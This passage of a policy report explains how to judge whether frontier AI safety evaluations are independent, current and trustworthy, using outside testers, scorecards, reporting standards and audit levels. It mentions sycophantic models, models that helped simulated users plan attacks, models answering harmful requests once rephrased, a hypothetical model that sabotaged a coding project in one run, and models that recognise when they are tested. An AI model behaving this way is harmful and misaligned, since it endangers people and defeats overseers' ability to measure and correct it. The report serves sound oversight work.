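Two examples from 2026 give an idea of the size of these effects. Both are measures of general capability, not safety.

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation published two scores for Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness (or scaffold) and 99.9% on one that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

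If ten evaluators had all used the standard harness, they would probably have agreed closely, but all ten would have missed how well Astra could perform with OpenAI's features. In a test of a dangerous ability, the higher figure would usually matter more, provided that people who might misuse the model could get the same features.

The scoring method can affect a result as much as the harness does. In June 2026, METR produced three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the model's attempts, and did not consider the figures robust. A reader who found the figures in separate documents could easily mistake them for three independent measurements.

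### What second evaluators have found

In the 2025 exchange, each company tested the other's public models through the ordinary developer interface, with some safety filters relaxed. Anthropic had a Claude-based agent play the user in long simulated conversations and used Claude to score the results. When the set-up instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks and shop for stolen identities, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

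OpenAI said that Anthropic's results generally matched problems it was already working on, and that o3's good results confirmed OpenAI's own results. But Anthropic also tested for some behaviours that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as leaking evidence of wrongdoing to the press or drifting into spiritual language in a very long conversation. When OpenAI tested Claude, it found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, and sometimes answered a harmful request if the user rephrased it as a question about the past. Anthropic described OpenAI's results as new evidence on research problems it was already pursuing.

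So neither company reported that the other had found a serious danger it had missed. This is weak evidence that there was none to find, because both had reason to play down anything they had missed, and all the models had already been public for some time.

Anthropic also tested the models with a second method, running another Claude-based agent 50 times on each. This agent chose its own lines of attack and mostly held short conversations. In the first method's long conversations, o3 had often done as well as Anthropic's best models or better, but with the second agent it did no better than the Claude 4 models. It is unclear which result is more accurate. The two methods disagreed about o3 even though they weren't fully independent, since Claude did the scoring in both.

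The clearest case of a second evaluator finding a problem is still the CAISI team's attack on ChatGPT Agent. The team probably succeeded because it brought its own expertise and tried to break the product. Another round of OpenAI's usual tests might not have found the problem.

Government institutes have also tested models together through an international network. In their first joint exercise, they tested a model on two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The first lesson Singapore's AI safety institute reports is that small differences in method can have a large effect on results. An institute that used only its own platform would have had trouble discovering this.

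A later exercise tested safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists participants from eight countries and the European Union, but they did not run nine separate evaluations. Singapore ran both models on its own platform for all ten languages, wrote the annotators' guide and led the analysis, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Kenya's team judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the report, but there is no record that it had access to the models themselves.

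A fault in Singapore's set-up could therefore have affected every language. The scoring was more independent, because human annotators checked an AI grader's marks on the answers to more than 6,000 translated prompts. In Kiswahili, results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. The exercise counts as one evaluation in how it drew out the models' behaviour, but it had several separate checks on the grader.

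In their third exercise, the institutes moved from testing conversations to testing agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that the best safety pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, while the highest rates in the earlier conversational exercise were around 99%. UK AISI cautions that the models, topics and amounts of data differed, so the drop is not a clean measurement. But even if only half of the drop is real, a developer's model could pass many conversational tests and still be unsafe as an agent.

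### Which outside assessments add independence

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three purposes for using outside assessors. The forum is an industry body, and its report describes what its member companies do or are considering.

The first purpose is confirmation, or checking the developer's work. The outsider may rerun the tests with the same prompts and scoring, which can expose mistakes in how the developer ran them but reproduces any fault in the questions or the grader. Or the outsider may review the design of the tests, which can expose bad questions but not mistakes in running them. A broader review asks whether the results support the developer's conclusion. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was confirmation of this kind.

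The forum calls the second purpose robustness. For this purpose, the assessor chooses its own methods or attacks the safeguards as a criminal might. The forum would also accept this work from a team inside the company, if that team is separate enough from the people who ran the original tests.

The last is supplementation, where the developer brings in an outside expert, such as a biosecurity specialist, to help design or run tests for its own use. The expert may make the tests much better, but they are still the developer's tests.

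Only robustness work reliably adds to the number of independent evaluations. Confirmation makes an existing evaluation more trustworthy and can also remove a shared cause of error. For example, if five tests use the same grader and experts re-mark a good sample of the answers from each, a fault in that grader is much less likely to affect all five unnoticed. If a system card mentions "external testing" without giving its purpose, readers can't tell whether it was robustness work or confirmation.

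### The researchers' letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September, soon after Amodei and Altman had endorsed embedded evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asks every frontier developer to embed several evaluation organisations and give them the same access as its own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' data. It also asks developers to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff.

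Some of the signatories run organisations that developers might hire, so they could benefit from the demand for more evaluators. The request for published disagreements is still a good one, because if four evaluators release a single agreed statement, outsiders can't tell whether they reached the same conclusion separately or whether three of them deferred to the fourth.

The letter is less clear about whether more than one organisation should evaluate each risk area. It asks for multiple organisations "across a range of priority risk areas". A developer could satisfy this by appointing one organisation for each area, which would leave each area with a single outside evaluation.

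In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that OpenAI had chosen four credible partners for its November programme. Their tasks mostly differ, though, so the programme doesn't provide four evaluations of any one hazard. METR's work probably overlaps with Apollo's, so the risk of a model acting against its developer may get two outside evaluations.

### The case against more evaluations

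Outside testing is expensive, and good evaluators are scarce. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the exchange with OpenAI took a lot of organisation, and they expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. OpenAI, however, found the tests fairly straightforward to run. Bowman and colleagues suggested publishing test materials for anyone to use, which would be cheaper. But if evaluators all use the same materials, their errors will be more strongly correlated, and the test items may also leak into training data.

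There is a strong case for a second independent evaluation of any severe hazard, even though duplication can seem wasteful when so few people can do the work. In the earlier example, where each test misses the hazard 30% of the time, a second independent test cuts the chance of missing it from 30% to 9%. The case for a fifth test is weak, because it only cuts the chance from 0.8% to 0.2%. The AI Security Institute has tried to choose areas that others don't already cover. This makes sense for each evaluator, but if all of them did it, no hazard would be evaluated twice.

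Security is a stronger objection, because every additional evaluator adds people who handle models with their safeguards switched off or know how to defeat them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. For a biology test, this risk may justify choosing one well-secured outside team over three. That team could use its own questions and graders inside the developer's secure systems, though it would then depend on the developer for access.

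More evaluations will also produce more conflicting results, and a developer could quote the most favourable one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, speaking to Jefferson Public Radio, compared this to the way bond sellers could shop for a rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Common standards would make results easier to compare, as the Frontier Model Forum hopes, but a fault in a common scaffold or grader would affect every evaluation that used it. It seems better to standardise how evaluators report their work and let them test in different ways.

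If one evaluator gets a model to complete a dangerous task and three others fail, the model can do the task, as long as someone has verified the success. Averaging the four results would hide this. The assessor should repeat the successful run to rule out a grading error, and then find out what the other three evaluators did differently.

### A rule for counting

An assessor can work from an evaluation record, a table of every safety evaluation the developer relies on, and go through it one hazard at a time:

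1. For each evaluation, write down who ran it, the test items, the scaffold and other methods of drawing out abilities, the grader, the access and the funder. Treat anything the developer won't disclose as shared.
2. Put two evaluations in the same group if they share items, a scaffold or a grader, unless someone has separately checked the shared part and found it sound.
3. If they share only an evaluator, a funder or the same restricted access, keep them apart but note the link next to the count.
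4. Count the groups. For a severe hazard, ask for at least two, including one from an outsider who used its own methods.

The minimum of two is a judgement based on how much a second independent test adds. Counting is cruder than using the formula for the effective number, but it doesn't require a value for r, which nobody has. A regulator could also use the count to decide how much credit a developer gets for an hour of red-teaming.

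In the June release from the earlier example, the two biology tests shared their questions and a faulty grader, so they form one group. That group doesn't count until experts have re-marked the answers. If the model still passes, the developer has one evaluation of the hazard. To get a second, the developer should ask another evaluator to write new questions and mark the answers using its own method.

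## Checking a developer from its published documents

An assessor can fill in much of an evaluation record without the developer's permission, because frontier developers publish a good deal about their tests. A regulator or insurer can use the same method to decide what to ask for in private. Published documents often show that a test is old, that several tests came from one evaluator, or that nobody has reported testing for a hazard, though they can't prove that a test went as the developer described it.

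### Filling in the evaluation record

The assessor should collect the developer's safety framework, the model's system card, later updates to both, and any reports that outside evaluators have published themselves. Developers revise their web pages, so it helps to save dated copies.

The evaluators' own reports matter because developers control how their system cards describe outside work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI has the final say over what its cards include, and Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of what outside testers found. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year.

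The next step is to list every evaluation the developer relied on when it decided to release the model. The list may leave out some of the tests in the system card. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic published scores on a set of AI research tasks but did not use them to decide whether the model could automate research. It relied instead on the trend in its models' overall capability and on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and observed their work. Nobody can repeat that judgement in the way an outsider could, in principle, repeat the tasks.

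Each evaluation then gets a row with its hazard, date, model version, evaluator, test items, scaffold, grader, access and funder. Dates and versions need careful checking because a developer may cite work on an older model. For example, the Future of Life Institute lists early results from a Panoplia Laboratories trial among the biology evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trial measured how much AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. The results may still be useful, but the row should show that they concern older models.

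If the documents don't give a fact, the assessor should write "not stated" rather than guess, and then ask the developer about it. A specific question, such as "Which version did you test, and on what date?", is harder to evade than a general request for comment. The developer also needs a reasonable deadline. The Future of Life Institute, for example, sent companies its survey on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The assessor then publishes the record, with the developer's answers next to the relevant entries and a note of any questions the developer didn't answer.

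### Six passes from an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Larkfield releases a model in mid-September and lists six evaluations in its system card. The model passed all of them. Three were the work of a contractor called Tern. The tests cover biology, hacking and loss of control, the hazard that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and escapes supervision. This is the assessor's record, without the columns for access and funding:

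| No. | Hazard and test | Date | Version tested | Evaluator | Scaffold and grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology: written questions on viruses | August | Released | Tern | Tern's scaffold and automatic grader |
| 2 | Biology: correcting failed laboratory protocols | August | Released | Tern | Tern's scaffold and automatic grader |
| 3 | Biology: planning tasks with a search tool | August | Released | Tern | Tern's scaffold; grader not stated |
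| 4 | Cyber: public hacking puzzles | August | Released | Larkfield | Larkfield's scaffold; automatic check |
| 5 | Cyber: attack on a simulated company network | September | Released | Government institute | Institute's scaffold; experts read the logs |
| 6 | Loss of control: chances to sabotage a coding project | May | Earlier | Larkfield | Larkfield's scaffold; AI grader |

Two of these evaluations are out of date. On the hacking puzzles, the model scored 97%, the same as Larkfield's previous model, and Larkfield argued that the risk had therefore not risen. But all the leading models score between 95% and 98%, so even a model much better at hacking could hardly have scored higher. (Real developers have this problem too. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all tests of this kind.) The sabotage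 test may still be good, but Larkfield trained the model further in July, so May's result no longer applies.

The three biology tests are recent, and Tern ran them on the released version. However, they all use Tern's scaffold, and the first two also share a grader. Larkfield didn't disclose the third test's grader, so the assessor treats it as shared too. The three tests therefore form one group under the counting rule.

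| Hazard | Evaluations listed | Up to date | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cyber | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Larkfield has one evaluation that counts for biology, one for cyber and none for loss of control. No hazard reaches the suggested minimum of two, even though biology appeared to have three passes.

The assessor sends Larkfield these findings, and Larkfield replies that biologists marked the third biology test by hand. That removes the doubt about the grader but doesn't change the count, because the scaffold is still shared. Larkfield also says that it reran the sabotage test on the released version in September and left the result out of the system card. If Larkfield publishes that result, the count for loss of control rises to one. The assessor should label the result as the developer's statement, since only someone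 with access to Larkfield's private records could confirm when the test took place and on which version.

### What public scorecards have found

For its latest index, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. It used public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

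Risk assessment is the domain closest to the evaluation record. It covers a developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, and rewards for people who report flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got C+ for risk assessment, Meta got D+ and xAI got D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

One indicator in this domain asks whether outsiders tested the model before release. It judges their independence by whether they are affiliated with the company, whether they control their methods and access, and whether they can publish freely. The institute recorded the following:

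| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Longest continuous access | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AI Security Institute | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, AI Security Institute | Two to three weeks | Offered to all; some decline |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Paid |
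| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty, SecureBio, Frontier Design | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Not stated | Not stated |

Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such testing, and the institute found no public mention of any by Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

Counting the names in this table would exaggerate how much independent testing took place. Meta has the longest list, but four of its eight organisations worked on biology in roles that included threat modelling, designing experiments and interpreting results. Much of that sounds like help with Meta's own tests. Apollo Research worked for three of the developers, so a flaw in its methods could affect what all three believe about loss of control. The longest access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported was shorter than the 20 business days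 that the AEF-1 disclosure standard suggests. In the previous edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute recorded that an outside tester had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro for three to five weeks, so Google's longest access seems to have shrunk.

Another indicator is whether outside experts have checked the developer's own evaluations. The institute entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. It considered only evidence up to 3 June, so its entries don't cover METR's work inside Anthropic that autumn.

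For SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gives a score for each company and criterion, with the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute a particular mark. The Future of Life Institute's grades are harder to challenge because it keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

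Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have written much better frameworks by borrowing from each other. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on the criterion for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing important actions. An assessor who compares a framework worded this way with a system card may be unable to tell whether the developer kept its commitments.

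These percentages reflect the commitments Stelling and colleagues found in the documents, and a company might test more or less than it promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute's experts did their own grading of frameworks but used SaferAI's criteria and evidence, so a company's poor results in both reviews aren't fully independent of each other.

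### Do popular benchmarks cover the EU's list of risks?

A developer could fill a system card with benchmark scores and still leave a hazard untested. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for the European Union's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists capabilities and tendencies that developers should consider when assessing severe risks.

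Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documents of five large developers to find the benchmarks those developers used most. They chose five of these, added a newer one called Humanity's Last Exam, and collected 194,955 questions in total. They used a language model to match each question to the categories in the code, and had human experts label a sample of 597 questions to check the model's matches.

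On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions were about the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. No question in the collection tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI without human help.

The choice of benchmarks helps explain the zero. The six benchmarks consist of questions about general knowledge, common sense, reasoning, social bias and false beliefs, and were not designed to test whether a model could escape supervision. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks. Their result shows that a high score on popular benchmarks is no evidence about loss-of-control hazards, but it doesn't show that developers ignore them. Google DeepMind, for example, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro four tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness, meaning how well a model understands its own circumstances.

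An assessor can use the same method on a single developer by listing the hazards in a table and then matching each evaluation to one. The table makes it obvious when a hazard has no evaluation, which is easy to overlook in a system card of several hundred pages.

### What reporting standards ask developers to disclose

The record would be easier to fill in if developers reported the same facts each time. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a template for the context readers need to interpret an evaluation. It covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, their access and resources, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

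The most useful item for judging a test's age is the "obsolescence criteria", the changes after which readers should no longer rely on the result. Examples include substantial further training, a new component in the system or a new use for it. Evaluators should also state whether and when they will repeat the test. If Larkfield had listed further training among its criteria, any reader could have seen that May's sabotage test no longer applied.

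The items on identity, selection, pay and access help a reader judge independence. So does a description of the scaffold, test items and grader, if it is detailed enough to show whether two tests share them.

Few developers or evaluators disclosed much of this. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for no information on an item, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. Scores averaged 0.86 across all items and 0.35 for access and resources. They averaged only 0.15 for selection and pay, because 17 of the 20 reports gave no information on either. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Reporting may have improved since, but the gaps in payment disclosure in the 2026 index suggest that it hasn't improved enough.

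McCaslin and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a more specialised standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, because developers often published too little for outsiders to judge whether a test was any good. It sets out 28 criteria and gives examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing reports, and outsiders can use it to grade the finished reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three model reports from the spring of 2025, before the standard existed.

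The first version of STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, so a developer could follow it fully and disclose nothing about its hacking tests. An assessor would do best to use STREAM to judge the quality of a biology test, and Audit Cards or AEF-1 to find out who ran the test and under what conditions.

### How public evidence can mislead

The easiest mistake is to assume that a developer didn't do something because it didn't report it. xAI answered the survey for the institute's previous edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025. xAI said that outside testers, whom it did not name, had had access for more than five weeks. In 2026 it didn't return the survey, and the institute could find no details of outside testing in the system card for xAI's newer model. xAI may have stopped using outside testers, or it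 may only have stopped answering questions. Z.ai's reply that it had commissioned no testing is much stronger evidence that none took place.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that some developers also tell government institutes things they don't publish. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. An assessor can fairly treat an undisclosed grader as shared, because credit requires evidence, but shouldn't accuse the developer of sharing it.

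An assessor can also make the opposite mistake and trust a thorough report too much. Good reporting makes bad testing easier to find, but it doesn't improve the testing. Staufer and colleagues scored only how fully each report covered an item, so a developer could get full marks for the item on review by admitting that nobody had reviewed its work and explaining why.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one test, and the tests are independent. If the developer commits to six tests in advance, the model will pass all six about 0.07% of the time. If the developer instead runs ten tests and publishes only six passes, the published record will look the same, but the model will pass at least six tests about 4.7% of the time, roughly 65 times as often.

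An outside assessor can't see the four missing tests, but can compare a system card with the framework and with the previous card, and ask about anything that has disappeared. For example, Anthropic ran two human uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. There may be a good reason, since Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 less capable than another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, but the assessor should still ask why there were no trials.

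Overall grades mix testing with policy. The Future of Life Institute's overall grade counts whistleblowing rules, work for the military, and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. It also counts whether the company answered the institute's survey, so a company that doesn't respond can lose marks both for that and for the missing information. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI overall, by 2.66 to 2.28 on a scale where an A is worth 4. In risk assessment both got a C+, but the institute put OpenAI ahead. An insurer interested in testing should use the risk assessment grade rather than the overall one.

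Even the domain grade combines how thoroughly a company tests with how well it controls serious harms. To earn a C, a company needs "partial assessments" and must have serious harms "mostly controlled". No grade would fit a developer whose excellent tests revealed a harm it couldn't yet control.

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index wasn't suited to its way of developing models. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection has some merit for indicators that depend on the developer still controlling the model after release. It has much less for tests before release, because a developer can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. An assessor should print a reply like this even when it seems unconvincing, so that readers can judge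 it for themselves.

### Security reasons for withholding detail

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A developer that published the exact steps at which its model failed to plan a biological attack would show attackers where they need other help. Criminals can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes the flaw, which is presumably why OpenAI requires participants in its reward scheme for biological jailbreaks to sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI also requires evaluators to get its approval before publishing results of pre-release evaluations, to protect confidential information. It told the Future of Life Institute that some of its testers, including government institutes, themselves prefer not to make their full findings public.

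An evaluation record needs very little sensitive material. Security can explain why a developer withholds a result or a set of questions, but it rarely explains why one withholds the date of a test, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing it. The same is true of the version tested, the number of weeks an evaluator had, and who paid. A developer can also disclose that two tests share a grader without revealing any questions. Where an evaluator's staff need privacy, Staufer and colleagues suggest describing their backgrounds anonymously and as a group, and they recommend redacting other sensitive details.

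If an assessor publishes a finding that nobody has tested a model's safeguards against a new jailbreak, attackers learn what to try. It would be sensible to give the developer that finding privately and allow a short, fixed period for a retest before publishing it.

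## Auditing the evaluations from inside the company

Larkfield, the invented developer, said that biologists had marked the third biology test by hand and that it had rerun the sabotage test on the released model in September. Outsiders couldn't check either claim using public information, but an auditor with access to Larkfield's staff and records could. In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims and practices.

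### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the developer should first agree in writing on which hazards, products and dates the audit covers. The auditor then lists every version of the model in use, including any that only employees can reach, and records a digital fingerprint of each model file along with its tools, filters and standing instructions. This requires access to the developer's register of models and to the settings of the live product. The fingerprints show whether someone has substituted another model, but not whether the developer left a model off the register. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers run many versions at once, some of them riskier than the public product. An accurate audit of one system can therefore still mislead people about the company.

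Next, the auditor needs a full list of the tests Larkfield ran, including those it never reported. The safety team's list isn't enough, because anyone hiding a bad result would leave it out. The records of the company's computing cluster show which jobs ran, when, and on which version. Suppose they show four runs of the sabotage test in September, and the model behaved well in three but sabotaged the project in the fourth. Larkfield would have told the truth about rerunning the test but left out the result that mattered most. Cluster records won't include a test run on rented computers or one a contractor reported by phone, so the auditor should also ask Tern and any other contractors for their own lists.

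The auditor then compares the logs with each published claim, using the full transcripts, the grader's marks and the time of each run. For the third biology test, the auditor also needs the biologists' marking sheets, which Tern may hold, so Larkfield has to get Tern to cooperate. The comparison exposes wrong dates, wrong versions and failures left out of an average. It won't expose changes the developer made to the logs before the auditor arrived, unless the logging system preserves every earlier entry.

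The auditor then reruns a sample of the tests, which requires the model, the original scaffold and grader, and enough computing time. If a developer relies on 40 evaluations and has misreported four of them, a random sample of five has a 43% chance of including at least one of the four. The chance rises to 70% for a sample of ten and 95% for a sample of 20. If only one result is false, a sample of ten has a 25% chance of including it. It therefore makes sense to rerun the tests that most influenced the release and choose the others at random. A rerun repeats any fault in the questions or the grader. It also proves little if the developer supplies a safer model than its customers get, so the auditor should send the same prompts to the public product and compare the answers.

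The auditor should also add tests that the developer has never seen. To run them, the auditor needs a version of the model with its safeguards switched off and a secure environment where the developer can't watch, since the developer could otherwise train its next model on the questions. Such environments are at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues mention one that its makers have tried with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that neither organisation uses in production. Even new tests can miss an ability that takes better prompting or extra training to draw out, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

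Interviews can reveal things the logs don't contain, such as a test that engineers wanted to run but abandoned for lack of time. The auditor must be free to choose whom to interview and to talk to them without a manager in the room. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. But interviews will miss a deception that only a few people know about, or one that employees are afraid to mention.

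Finally, the auditor should state when the findings expire. The auditor therefore needs a right to be told about later changes to the model and its safeguards, or an automatic feed that reports them. If the developer conceals a change, the findings will seem valid when they aren't.

A developer may refuse access at any of these steps. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor then draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do, unless the developer has a good reason for refusing. If Larkfield wouldn't show the September logs, the auditor should treat the sabotage test as out of date.

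### The four AI Assurance Levels

What an audit can establish depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that trust explicit. Several co-authors work for organisations that developers might hire as auditors, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in more auditing. But the paper also lists what each level would fail to detect.

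| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems partly from the inside; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
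| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, decision and relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced visits by separately chosen teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

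Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year, given some investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommend that frontier developers have at least an AAL-1 audit and that the most advanced ones soon aim for AAL-2.

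At AAL-1, Larkfield's auditor could report finding no evidence of sabotage in three weeks of testing. The auditor probably wouldn't learn of the failed run in September, because Larkfield would decide which documents to hand over. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to catch a company that reports only its favourable results, and the lowest at which the auditor confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. An insurer or regulator that wants to know whether a developer's evaluations are up to date should therefore ask for AAL-2. An AAL-1 audit would add some new tests but leave many of the old ones unverified.

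AAL-3 is for people who suspect a company is hiding something. Its auditors would track the company's computing use closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

### Findings that lapse

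An audit can go out of date just as a test can. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors write down the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Larkfield's auditor might write that a finding about sabotage holds for the September version of the model with its current tools. If Larkfield then lets the model send email, the finding lapses that day, even if Larkfield considers the change unimportant. A rule like this would have helped with Google's Deep Think update, where Google itself judged whether the old tests still applied.

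Choosing the assumptions is difficult because developers adjust filters and instructions all the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that even modest adjustments can alter the risk. Few findings would last a week if every adjustment cancelled them, but if only a new model name did, a developer could add tools and training for months without losing one. A reasonable compromise is to cancel a finding after any major change on a written list, and to run automatic tests after minor changes and cancel the finding if the results are bad.

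Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors check things more often if they change quickly. An auditor might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, look again after a release or serious incident, and monitor the product's settings and behaviour continuously.

### Periodic audits and embedded evaluators

Continuous checking is easier for evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic argues in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training and follow decisions about its release. An embedded evaluator at Larkfield might have seen the failed sabotage run the same afternoon, whereas a periodic auditor would have had to find it months later, after the company had notice of the visit and time to prepare.

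Visitors also run out of time. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first, then were invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

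METR's work on Anthropic gives some idea of what extra access can add. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, was much lighter and relied only on the company's internal report.

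The assessment of automated AI research that METR published in November went much deeper. It took 11 weeks and covered models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR interviewed staff and polled them on the company's Slack. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates came from informal polls and are weak evidence of how much more work the staff actually did, but a visitor who could only read documents might not have learned of them.

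METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the same access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the level at which the company is supposed to become more alert. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for this judgement.

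Embedding also carries risks, because evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may adopt the staff's assumptions or hope for a job there. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the way regulators permanently station inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the largest American banks already had resident inspectors before the 2008 financial crisis.

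Embedding also ties up scarce evaluators. Six METR employees are more than a tenth of its staff, and placing six at each of five developers would take more than half. Evaluators who know a developer's secrets also become a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

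The best arrangement seems to be an embedded team that gathers evidence continuously and a separate auditor that checks the team's work every year or so. The auditor would have no colleagues at the developer to protect and could compare several companies. If only one team is available for a hazard and an auditor would get only a few days, the developer should choose the embedded team.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

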